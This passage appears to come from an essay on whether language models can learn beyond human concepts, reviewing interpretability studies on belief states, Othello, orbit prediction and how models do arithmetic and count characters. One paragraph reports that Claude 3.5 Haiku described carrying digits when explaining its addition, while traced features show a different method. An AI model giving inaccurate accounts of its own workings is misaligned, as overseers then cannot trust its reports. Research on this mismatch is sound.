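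A model that can run code or query a sensor gets back readings that no person phrased. The readings enter the model's context, so it can use them within that task, although its parameters stay the same. If developers also train on the results, the readings can shape what the model represents from then on. The readings still arrive as tokens, so in a narrow sense the model still learns only from text. But the argument that this text imposes the human level depends on the premise that the world always reaches the text through someone's concepts, which is false of these readings.

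Farrell and colleagues point out that even the newer models that write out a chain of thought regularly begin from a dialogue with a human user. The problems do come from people, but a problem posed in everyday words can have a solution that depends on much finer details, as often happens in debugging a program. Rothschild raises a more serious difficulty. In a note from May 2026, he says that reasoning models support his view that language makes general inference tractable by leaving things out. If he is right, a model could learn about switch 1 from outcomes and still do most of its general reasoning in language that favours summaries like "most of the switches were on". English can describe each switch individually, but doing so takes more words, and with a million switches it would be impractical for a person or a model.

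## Do networks recover the hidden causes of the data they predict?

The arguments so far concern what a network could learn from its data. Finding out what networks do learn takes experiments, which are hard to run on ordinary text because nobody has a full list of the causes behind it. Researchers therefore define a process with hidden states, use it to generate sequences that don't include those states, train a network to predict the sequences, and then look for the states in its activations.

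### A belief state, worked by hand

A hypothetical machine has two hidden states and prints a's and b's. In state 1 it prints "a" with probability 0.8, and in state 2 with probability 0.3. After each symbol it switches to the other state with probability 0.1. A reader sees only the printout and initially treats the two states as equally likely.

Suppose the first symbol is "a". By Bayes' rule, the probability that the machine was in state 1 when it printed the symbol is

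$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.40}{0.55} \approx 0.727.$$

The machine may have switched since then, so the probability that it is in state 1 now is

$$0.727 \times 0.9 + 0.273 \times 0.1 \approx 0.682.$$

The reader should expect another "a" with probability $0.682 \times 0.8 + 0.318 \times 0.3 \approx 0.641$. After the switching step, the probability of state 1 rises to 0.781 if the next symbol is "a" and falls to 0.404 if it is "b".

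The pair (0.682, 0.318) is the reader's *belief state*, the probability distribution over hidden states that an ideal predictor holds after the symbols so far. In general, if $\eta$ is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, then the belief state after symbol $x$ is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where the entry $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that a machine in state $i$ prints $x$ and moves to state $j$, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones that makes the new probabilities add up to one. Anyone who knows how the machine works and has the belief state can throw away the rest of the printout without predicting any worse.

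With this machine it is hard to tell a belief state from a forecast of the next symbol. If $p$ is the probability of state 1, the chance of an "a" is $0.3 + 0.5p$, so a network that stored only that forecast would pass any test for $p$. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, describe a process in which different belief states can give the same forecast. It repeatedly produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. A reader who joins at an unknown point and sees 01 knows that the random digit comes next, while one who sees 10 can't tell which of the two digits was random. Both give the next symbol a 50% chance of being 0, but only the first knows that the symbol after that will be a 0.

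### A fractal in the residual stream

Shai and colleagues ran their main experiment on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. A belief about which state the process is in consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so one can draw it as a point in a triangle. The beliefs an ideal predictor holds as it reads the symbols form a fractal in this triangle. The researchers trained a small transformer on the symbols and recorded its residual stream, which has 64 numbers at each position. When they fitted a linear map from those numbers to the triangle, the resulting points formed the fractal.

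A linear map can find patterns that aren't there, so the researchers fitted theirs on only 20% of the inputs. The fractal still appeared in the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input and refitted the map, it sent every input to the middle of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually over training, so the untrained architecture can't be its source.

Mess3 has the same weakness as the two-state machine, because its belief states and its next-symbol forecasts are linear functions of each other. A second process avoids this problem. It outputs two random bits and then a third bit that indicates whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next symbol. Distances between the network's representations of these states closely matched the distances between the true belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect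 match), but matched the distances between forecasts much less well ($R^2 = 0.31$). So the network kept distinctions that it didn't need for predicting the next symbol.

Those distinctions were missing from the last layer, though. Shai and colleagues recovered the full geometry only when they combined the activations of all the layers. Their explanation is that the last layer only has to predict the next symbol, so distinctions that don't affect that prediction can disappear before the last layer. A researcher who had probed only that layer would have concluded that the network never represented those distinctions.

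*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that recurrent networks, an older architecture that reads one symbol at a time, develop the same geometry. The number of joint hidden states grows exponentially with the number of hidden parts, which could make the approach hard to extend to anything as complicated as language. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) addresses this problem by training a transformer on a process made of five parts. Representing beliefs about every combination of the parts would take 242 dimensions, while representing a separate belief about each part takes only 10. (The figures fit five parts with three states each, since $3^5 - 1 = 242$ and $5 \times 2 = 10$.) The transformer converged to the 10-dimensional version, even when the parts depended on one another in a chain. *Beliefs in feedback*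 (2026) extends the idea to two interacting agents and finds separate representations of each agent's beliefs.

### Hidden states in full-size language models

All of these networks learned only from the toy process. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, instead gave six open-source language models with up to about nine billion parameters sequences from 40 toy processes as prompts. Each prompt was a string of 20,000 letters such as "F Q V F Q", with no explanation. The researchers designed most of the processes for the study, so the models' training data is unlikely to have included them.

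The models' forecasts improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the belief states from the residual stream with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. The models therefore inferred the process from the prompt and tracked its hidden state. But in the model that Balcells and colleagues examined most closely, the forecasts were typically only about as good as those of a predictor that uses the last four or so letters, so the activations contained more relevant information than the output used.

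To test whether the models use these belief states, Balcells and colleagues replaced the activations at the last ten positions with ones that encoded a different belief. The forecasts then matched the inserted belief better than the one implied by the actual letters. Inserting a random belief didn't move the forecasts towards the target. The researchers acknowledge that a belief state includes a next-letter forecast, and that the edit might work through that part alone. They found a way to steer the rest of the belief, but couldn't establish that it affects predictions further ahead. They also chose fairly predictable processes, so the result may not hold for less predictable ones.

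Prose is harder to experiment on than strings of letters. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, addressed this by generating prose with a hidden variable built in. A "teacher" language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea steered it, at every token, along one of eight unrelated sparse autoencoder directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and each stayed active for about 20 tokens on average before the steering switched to one of its two neighbours. The documents look fairly natural and don't mention the directions or the ring. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on them from scratch.

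An ideal observer who knew the ring and the teacher's exact probabilities could identify the active direction 76% of the time. A probe on the trained transformer was right 58% of the time, and it explained about half of the variation in the ideal observer's beliefs ($R^2 = 0.49$). Most of that $R^2$ comes from recognising the current kind of text, since a control network trained on documents where the direction jumped at random instead of moving around the ring scored 0.41. The networks differed more clearly in how they arranged the eight directions. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each direction, using only tokens from before the first switch so that neighbouring directions could not affect the averages. The true ring order fitted the main network's averages better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders, but it did not stand out in the control networks.

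This result bears directly on confinement because the network formed a variable that no word in its training text stands for, from evidence of less than 0.15 bits per token. But a model wrote the text, the experimenter picked a variable that leaves a trace at every token, and each of the eight directions was already a feature of the teacher. Nobody has done the equivalent for text that people wrote. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for belief states in ordinary prose, but no one has the true labels to check them against.

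### The board behind the moves

The best-known experiment of this kind is older. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Each token stands for the square where a player has just put a disc. A move can flip many of the opponent's discs, but the list doesn't record which, and the network was never given the board. Li's group trained probes to read the state of every square from the activations. Probes that were small neural networks could do this, but linear probes did badly. The group then edited the activations so that a probe would read a different board, and Othello-GPT's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on that board.

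In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that a linear probe works well if it classifies each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The first linear probes had done poorly because researchers had trained them to classify discs as black or white, while the network's code was simpler when described in terms of whose turn it was.

Othello-GPT convinced many people that sequence prediction can produce a *world model*, meaning internal variables that track the state of what the data are about and that the network uses to predict. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "World Model"?, turn this into a set of tests. Let $w$ be the state of the world, $\alpha$ the process that turns it into an input, and $f_1$ the part of the network that computes the activations. The activations contain a world model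 if there are simple functions $\varphi$ and $g$ with

$$\varphi(w) = g(f_1(\alpha(w))).$$

Here $\varphi$ maps the world to a simplified state, as a floor plan simplifies a living room, and $g$ is a probe that reads the same state from the activations.

Both functions have to be simple, or the definition would admit anything. For a world model to count as *learned*, Li and colleagues also require that no equally simple function can read it straight from the input. Counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of the world's geography, so finding such a map inside a language model doesn't show that the model learned it in this sense. The Othello board is a better example of a learned world model, because determining which discs have flipped takes more than adding up moves. Under this definition, accurate prediction doesn't prove that a system has a world model, since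 a program could play perfect tic-tac-toe from a lookup table without any model of the game.

### Planets without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test for a world model differently, by looking at how a trained network generalises when it learns something new. Their main example comes from the history of astronomy. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses and could predict them very well. Newton explained the orbits with forces that also explained much else.

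Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and wrote each out as a sequence of positions. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to continue the sequences. On new solar systems its predictions were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

They then applied a test they call an *inductive bias probe*. They invented 100 tasks whose correct answers depended only on the true state of the system, which here means the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. For each task, they fine-tuned the network on 100 examples and recorded its predictions for other inputs. The probe uses only these predictions and doesn't read activations. If the network relies on the true state, two inputs with the same state should get the same answer in every task, and two inputs with different states should often get different answers. In the room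 with three switches, a network that relied only on the majority would fail the second requirement, because it would give 110 and 011 the same answer in every task.

The orbit network did poorly. It made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force directly. Newton's law makes this force proportional to

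$$\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun and $r$ is the distance between them. They then ran a *symbolic regression*, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on the network's predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't involve distance at all. When they gave the true state to a simple method that copies the answers of the nearest known cases, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

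Part of this failure could be due to the data. A light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so no network could infer that mass from the planet's positions, even though the force depends on it. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the network two force readings from each test system, which left only the distance to account for. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, where both move noticeably. The network still failed, this time predicting a force proportional to $m_1/e^r$.

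They also tested three commercial language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received the positions in five solar systems, with the force magnitudes for 10 of the 450 time steps in each system, and had to predict the remaining magnitudes. The results were mostly poor. The models can surely recite Newton's law, but they weren't told that the numbers were forces, and none of them connected the numbers to the law. The test was small, and all three models date from 2025.

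The networks' mistakes were more informative in Othello. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks trained on move lists to output the board. The predicted boards were often wrong, but the wrong boards frequently allowed the same legal moves as the true ones. The inductive bias probe also showed that the networks treated different boards more alike when the boards allowed the same next moves. The set of legal next moves is a coarse-graining of the board, and it is the one that next-token prediction directly rewards.

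But the networks must have learned more about the board than which moves are legal. When Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to identify which colour had more discs, it was right 96% of the time if it had first learned to predict moves and 75% if it started from scratch. It is hard to tell who is ahead from the legal moves alone, so they can't explain the difference. This is consistent with the earlier edits to Othello-GPT. A network can represent the board and use that representation to choose moves, without relying on it to learn an unrelated task from a hundred examples.

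### Fewer bins, noisier inputs and a shorter memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, set out to explain why the orbit network had failed. They changed three things.

The first was the tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. Training starts with a random vector for each token, so the network has to discover that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. When Liu and colleagues checked the trained network, they found that it had only partly done so. A circular orbit, mapped into its internal coordinates, came out as a fuzzy cloud, and a network that can't measure distance accurately can't compute a force that depends on distance. In simpler experiments, they found that the error in the learned map followed

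$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33},$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $V$ the number of bins. More data helped, and so did fewer bins. They could also avoid the problem entirely by feeding in coordinates as ordinary numbers.

With continuous coordinates, however, small errors accumulated when the network predicted many steps ahead, and the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off. So Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, which made the network robust to its own errors. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates beat tokens at every amount of data they tried, although Vafa and colleagues had found the opposite without noise.

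Neither change produced Newton's law. With a context of 100 positions, the network represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ around 0.998) and the force only roughly (around 0.9). When Liu and colleagues cut the context to the last two positions, the pattern reversed, with the force at 0.999 and the ellipse at about 0.9. Yet the network with the longer context predicted better, because it had learned Kepler's description, which was more useful than Newton's for predicting these orbits.

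The short context makes the Newtonian result less surprising than it sounds. For small time steps $\Delta t$, a planet's acceleration is roughly

$$\frac{\vec r_{i+1} - 2\vec r_i + \vec r_{i-1}}{\Delta t^2},$$

where $\vec r_i$ is its position at step $i$. A network that sees only $\vec r_{i-1}$ and $\vec r_i$ and correctly predicts $\vec r_{i+1}$ has therefore more or less computed the force already. Liu and colleagues also gave every solar system a sun of the same mass. If the mass had varied, as it did in the original experiment, two positions wouldn't have been enough to predict the third. And they tested for force with linear probes on the activations, without repeating the fine-tuning test that the original network had failed. Their result shows that these choices affect which variables a network forms. Whether the new network would carry Newtonian mechanics over to an unfamiliar task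 remains open.

### Causal rules learned from text

*Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses text rather than orbits or board games, so it is closer to the example of the room with the switches. The researchers invented worlds in which yes-or-no variables cause one another according to fixed logical rules, wrote descriptions of what happened in them, and fine-tuned language models on those descriptions. They then tested the models on predicting outcomes, reasoning about which things go together, and predicting the effects of interventions.

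The models learned individual rules. They could also handle a shift in how often different situations came up, if they had seen some examples from the new distribution. But they did poorly when they had to chain rules in new combinations, handle scenarios with a new structure, or apply what they had learned from one kind of question to another. The study concludes that the models learn local causal information but don't assemble it into an accurate causal model of the whole. For example, a language model might have learned the separate rules for the lamp and the buzzer but still fail to work out how to sound the buzzer in the dark.

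People's causal reasoning is patchy too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) gave everyday causal problems to 142 people and 46 language models. Both groups correctly answered that soup on a stove gets warmer when someone turns the stove on, but both often went wrong when the soup was on the table. People averaged 71%, and the strongest models scored higher, with DeepSeek-R1 at 90%. The study also found some neurons in the models that responded to a problem's abstract structure and others that responded to its specific content. Disrupting the content-specific neurons made the models' answers less like people's than disrupting the abstract ones did. So patchy causal reasoning is poor evidence that a model has a coarser picture of the world than people do.

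### Why the results differ

The experiments look contradictory, but much of the disagreement goes away once we ask what the training loss rewarded in each case. Call two histories $h$ and $h'$ equivalent if they lead to the same probabilities for everything that follows:

$$\Pr(\text{future} \mid h) = \Pr(\text{future} \mid h').$$

A network loses accuracy if it merges histories that imply different futures, but it gains nothing by distinguishing histories that imply the same future. Belief states draw exactly the distinctions a predictor needs, so Shai and colleagues were looking for something that the loss rewards directly. The loss doesn't reward representing force in the same way, because the ellipse of a planet's orbit, together with the planet's current position and speed along it, predicts the rest of the path just as well.

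Here too, a network cannot recover a hidden difference that has no effect on the data. If state 1 of the two-state machine were really two states that print and switch with the same probabilities, a network could not use the printout to distinguish them.

When several sets of variables predict the data equally well, which set a network learns depends on the architecture, the tokens and the context length. Liu and colleagues saw this when they changed the context length. Changing the data could also affect which set the network learns. Suppose a passing rocket nudged some of the simulated planets in mid-orbit. A network that fitted one ellipse to the whole past would go wrong after every nudge, because a single ellipse describes an orbit only while nothing disturbs it, whereas a network that computed forces from the last few positions would recover almost at once.

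The tests also differ in difficulty. Probing and editing activations examine the variables that a network uses for its usual task. The inductive bias probe tests whether the network relies on those variables when it learns something new, which is much more demanding. A network can pass the easier tests and fail this one, as the Othello networks did. Passing the easier tests is enough to refute the version of confinement that says a network can't form variables for hidden causes, but it doesn't establish that the network will reason with those variables in unfamiliar situations. The evidence on that so far is mostly discouraging for small networks trained on one kind of data.

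### How machines have rediscovered physical laws

Other researchers have got Newton's law out of data. Their successes are instructive because of how much they supplied in advance.

In 2009, Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson used an evolutionary search over formulas to recover conservation laws from recordings of swinging pendulums and other devices. They reported that their program had no prior knowledge of physics. Three years later, Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer showed that its scoring method already incorporated Newton's second law and Hamilton's equations, a general framework for mechanics.

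SINDy, a method from 2016 by Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz, is open about what it assumes. The user lists terms that might appear in the law, and the method looks for an equation such as

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \xi_1 + \xi_2 x + \xi_3 x^2 + \xi_4 \sin x + \dots$$

that fits the data with as many of the coefficients $\xi$ as possible equal to zero. This works well when the true law is short and its terms are on the list. It can't find a law whose terms nobody thought to include, and the user also has to know which quantity $x$ to measure.

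The closest comparison with Vafa and colleagues' work is a study by Pablo Lemos and others, who trained a neural network on thirty years of real data about the sun, the planets and their larger moons. Symbolic regression on this network returned Newton's law of gravitation, although the researchers had not supplied the masses. But they had built in Newton's second and third laws of motion and the assumption that physics is the same in every place and direction, so the network only had to learn how the force depends on mass and distance.

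Building in assumptions doesn't limit a system to laws that people already know. In 2020, Miles Cranmer and colleagues applied a similar method to simulations of dark matter, where no one had a formula. It produced a new formula that worked better on unfamiliar data than the network it came from. They had built in a general form, in which objects interact in pairs and only a few quantities matter. AI-Newton, a system from 2025, goes further by introducing concepts of its own. While rediscovering several laws from 46 simulated experiments, it introduced quantities that match mass, energy and force, concepts its developers hadn't given it. They did give it coordinates, the settings of each experiment, and rules for proposing new concepts.

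A language model's architecture builds in few assumptions of this kind, but its training data includes a great deal of physics. In 2025, Christopher Mower and Haitham Bou-Ammar used this in a system where a language model looks at the data and proposes candidate terms for SINDy, a job that used to need a human expert. The model learned these terms largely from what experts wrote.

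## Do language models compute in ways that no text describes?

Training text contains instructions as well as statements about the world. Many school books, for example, explain how to add two numbers by lining up the digits, adding each column and carrying. If a language model can only use methods that people wrote down, it should add in roughly this way. Researchers who traced arithmetic through several models found that they instead used sines and cosines, which probably no school book recommends for addition.

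### Adding on a clock

The first well-understood case came from a network trained on no text. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where the count starts again from 0 after 112, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. Each number was an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorised those pairs and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%.

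The model had learned to add numbers by adding angles, as can be done on an ordinary 12-hour clock. Measured clockwise from the top of the dial, 9 o'clock is at 270 degrees and 5 o'clock is at 150. The angles add up to 420 degrees, which is a full turn of 360 plus 60, and 60 degrees is 2 o'clock, five hours after nine. A full turn brings the hand back to where it started, so the method needs no extra rule for going past 12.

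The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and combines two angles with identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$

For 9 o'clock the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1. For 5 o'clock they are about −0.87 and 0.5. The identities give 0.5 and 0.87, which are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees.

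To pick an answer, the network scores every candidate $c$ by the cosine of the angle between $c$ and $a+b$, which is 1 when they coincide. A single dial with 113 positions would hardly work, because the positions next to the right answer score 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five dials, and only the right answer scores 1 on all of them. Each dial places the number $n$ at an angle of $2\pi k n/113$, with a different $k$ for each dial (14, 35, 41, 42 or 52). An answer that is wrong by 8, for example, scores 0.998 on the dial with $k=14$ but −0.99 on the dial with $k=35$.

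Nanda and colleagues found that this formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Deleting the five frequencies from the outputs reduced performance to chance, while deleting everything else lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest had been noise. Nobody had given the network any trigonometry, but training did penalise large weights, and without that penalty or something like it the network only memorised its training examples.

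Periodic codes also appear in quite different networks, such as an image generator that learned modular addition from pictures (*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, 2026). But a periodic code doesn't determine every detail of the procedure. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can produce a qualitatively different mechanism.

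Multiplication looked much messier at first. When researchers broke the multiplying networks down into the same waves, they found every frequency at once and concluded that the method was less interpretable. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the mess to the choice of waves, which did not suit multiplication. These networks turn multiplication into addition by using *discrete logarithms*. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with $2 = 3^2$ and $6 = 3^3$. To multiply 2 by 6, one adds the exponents to get $3^5$, which is 5 modulo 7, the same remainder that 12 leaves. In waves suited to multiplication, the network's method is as tidy as it was for addition.

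### Numbers on a helix

Those networks did only modular arithmetic. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the clock in three general language models with six to eight billion parameters (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B). When given two numbers below 100 to add, the models were correct between 77% and 98% of the time.

In the residual stream, the representation of a number turned out to combine a component that rises steadily with the number and four circles, on which the number goes round once every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. A line and a circle together make a helix, like the handrail of a spiral staircase. Kantamneni and Tegmark write the activations for a number $a$ as

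$$h_a \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\right], \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100,$$

where the matrix $C$ places the helix in the model's activation space.

When adding 36 and 59, the two numbers sit at 216 and 324 degrees on the circle of period 10. These add up to 540, or 180 after a full turn, which is the position of 5. On the circle of period 100, they sit at 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342, the position of 95. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the period-100 circle, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the period-10 circle, they are 36 degrees apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that this is why the models use circles, since they could in principle add along the straight component alone but would make more mistakes.

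To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers ran a model on a sum, replaced its activations for the first number with the point on the fitted helix for another number, and measured how much the score of the answer to the new sum rose. In GPT-J, copying in the other number's real activations raised the score by 8.34 at the best layer, and the helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. A general-purpose compression raised it by 6.13 and a polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect on the answer.

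Kantamneni and Tegmark followed the procedure further in GPT-J. A few attention heads copy the helices for both numbers to the last position, the feed-forward blocks of layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer. One per cent of the neurons is enough to get 80% of the prompts right. When they replaced the inputs to those neurons with fitted waves, the model kept roughly 75% of that performance. They couldn't isolate the middle step, where the model would have to multiply sines by cosines, so they infer it from its inputs and outputs. The helix also did worse than the general-purpose compression at multiplying by 1.5, so the models probably represent more about numbers than the helix captures.

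GPT-J dates from 2021, so its training text can't have included the 2023 account of the clock. But the text did supply decimal notation, and in training the model learned a way of adding that suits it. The five frequencies of the modular network have no connection with how anyone writes numbers, whereas GPT-J's periods of 2, 5 and 10 fit decimal notation, in which the last digit repeats every ten and determines whether a number is even. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the period of 100 partly because we count in tens, so it is weaker evidence of this fit.

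### Or a bag of small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama 3 models, and reached a different conclusion. They think the models do arithmetic with a large collection of rules of thumb rather than a single procedure. One neuron in Llama3-8B becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when the answer has a certain last digit. No single rule is enough to answer "226 − 68", but many of them raise the score of 158, which ends up with the highest total.

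They first identified the parts of the model that matter by copying activations between prompts. They kept the components that changed the answer and froze the rest at their average values. By their measure, the components they kept accounted for 96% of the full model's performance. About 200 neurons per layer were responsible for most of this, and an automatic procedure matched 91% of these neurons to some rule. They then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. On problems the rule covers, accuracy started at 95% and fell by an average of 29%, more than on other problems. Switching off the neurons for several applicable rules at once reduced accuracy far more. In Pythia, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

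Nikankin and colleagues also looked at copies of Pythia saved during training. The rules built up gradually from early on, with no sign that they replaced an earlier mechanism. When Llama3-8B got a problem wrong, plenty of rules still applied, but their total support for the right answer was slightly lower than when it got problems right. Nikankin and colleagues contrast this unreliability with a true algorithm. That contrast is weaker than it seems, because a clock with noisy dials would also make mistakes.

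The two accounts may describe much the same thing. Kantamneni and Tegmark model the input to each neuron as a sum of waves in the first number, the second number and their total. If a neuron responds strongly only near the top of its wave, a wave of period 2 in the first number gives the rule "the first number is even", and a wave of period 10 in the total gives "the answer ends in 5". The residual stream could then hold a helix while each neuron appears to follow a separate rule. The researchers still disagree about whether the rules work together as one procedure, and the answer depends on the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the clock may be one method among several. Nikankin and colleagues, who regard waves as part of a more complicated mechanism, acknowledge that they defined their rule types by patterns people can recognise. It is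 also unclear whether a network has a single correct decomposition.

On either account, nobody has found these models carrying the one.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku does addition. They trained a *replacement model* with 30 million features. It resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce the output of Haiku's feed-forward blocks. For each prompt, they then drew an *attribution graph*, a diagram showing which active features raise or lower others as the model works out its answer.

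For 36 + 59, the graph divides into two paths. On the approximate path, a feature for adding something near 57 leads to one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which leads to one for a sum near 92. On the last-digit path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates one for a sum ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5. Many people also know by heart that 6 and 9 make 15, but they don't usually estimate the total separately and combine the two results.

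The 6-plus-9 feature is also active in passages that don't mention addition. One is a table of astronomical observations, in which each observation lasts 38 or 39 minutes and the current one began at minute 6, so the next number should be 45. Another is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Counting from 1959, the year before the journal was founded, volume 36 belongs to 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6-plus-9 feature in Claude with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is a strong test because changing one step of the supposed procedure changed the answer's last digit to the one the procedure implies.

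They also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues explain the mismatch by pointing out that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, while it learned to do arithmetic by getting answers right. So human text determined how Claude describes addition but not how it adds. (One wrong explanation doesn't establish how far people can trust what models report about themselves.)

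The share of behaviour that this method explains is harder to state than for the smaller models. In *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tested a replacement for a small 18-layer model on prompts that excluded the easiest predictions. It chose the same next token as the original on 50% of them. To study a particular prompt, researchers add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly, but these terms have no interpretation. They then usually cut the graph to about a tenth of its nodes, which loses about 20% of the behaviour it had explained. Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on roughly a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose to publish successes. The addition features respond in regular patterns across all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but while the study shows that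 such a procedure exists in Claude, it doesn't establish how much of Claude's arithmetic relies on it.

### Counting characters without seeing them

Much of the text online, such as old emails, source code and court rulings, has lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict where the next line break falls, a model needs the number of characters in the current line, the maximum width and the length of the next word. A person can see that a word won't fit, but a language model receives a sequence of tokens with no indication of how many characters each contains.

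In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width. They wrapped prose at maximum widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5, and found that by the third line the model usually put the breaks in the right places.

The first attention heads estimate the number of characters since the last break. They multiply the number of tokens since the break by an average token length of about four characters, then correct the result when recent tokens are longer or shorter than average. Five heads in the first layer predict the true count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

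The model stores the number of characters in a line of text as a position on a curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions held 95% of the variation among the 150 averages. In those six dimensions, the averages trace a single winding curve, with the counts in order. On a straight line, either the activations at one end would have been enormous or the counts would have been too close together to distinguish. A separate dimension for every count would have required 150 dimensions. Ten features divide the curve into overlapping stretches. One is active when a line has between 35 and 55 characters, and another when it has between 45 and 65.

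A curve is also useful because the model can rotate it. Line widths lie on a similar curve, and certain attention heads rotate the two curves so that each character count lines up with a slightly larger line width. Such a head responds when the line is nearly full. A single head can give much the same signal with 5 characters left as with 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets. Late in the model, the number of characters left and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular directions, and a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. On real data, a classifier based on that boundary scored 0.91 at telling line breaks from other tokens, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

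In Gurnee and colleagues' main example, lines are up to 50 characters wide, the current line has reached 42, and the next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters including its space and full stop. The word would not fit, and the model predicts a line break. By replacing the part of the activations that encodes 42 with the average for other counts, they could switch the prediction between the line break and the word. They needed to change only six dimensions of the activations to do this. Deleting those dimensions made the model's predictions much worse where a line break came next, but made little difference elsewhere.

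The geometry also appears in models other than Claude. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated part of the work on open models with up to about nine billion parameters. Linear probes recovered the position in the line with a peak $R^2$ of 0.87 in Gemma-2-9B, 0.85 in Qwen3-8B and 0.79 in Llama3.1-8B, and averages for successive positions again formed an orderly curve. The peak for GPT-2 was only 0.36. Its largest version put line breaks in the right place 20% of the time, compared with 64% for the smaller Pythia-410m. T-Tech suspects this is because the models were trained on different amounts of formatted text. The study used probes but no interventions, so it is evidence that these models represent the count, but not that they use it as Claude does.

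### What the procedures imply for confinement

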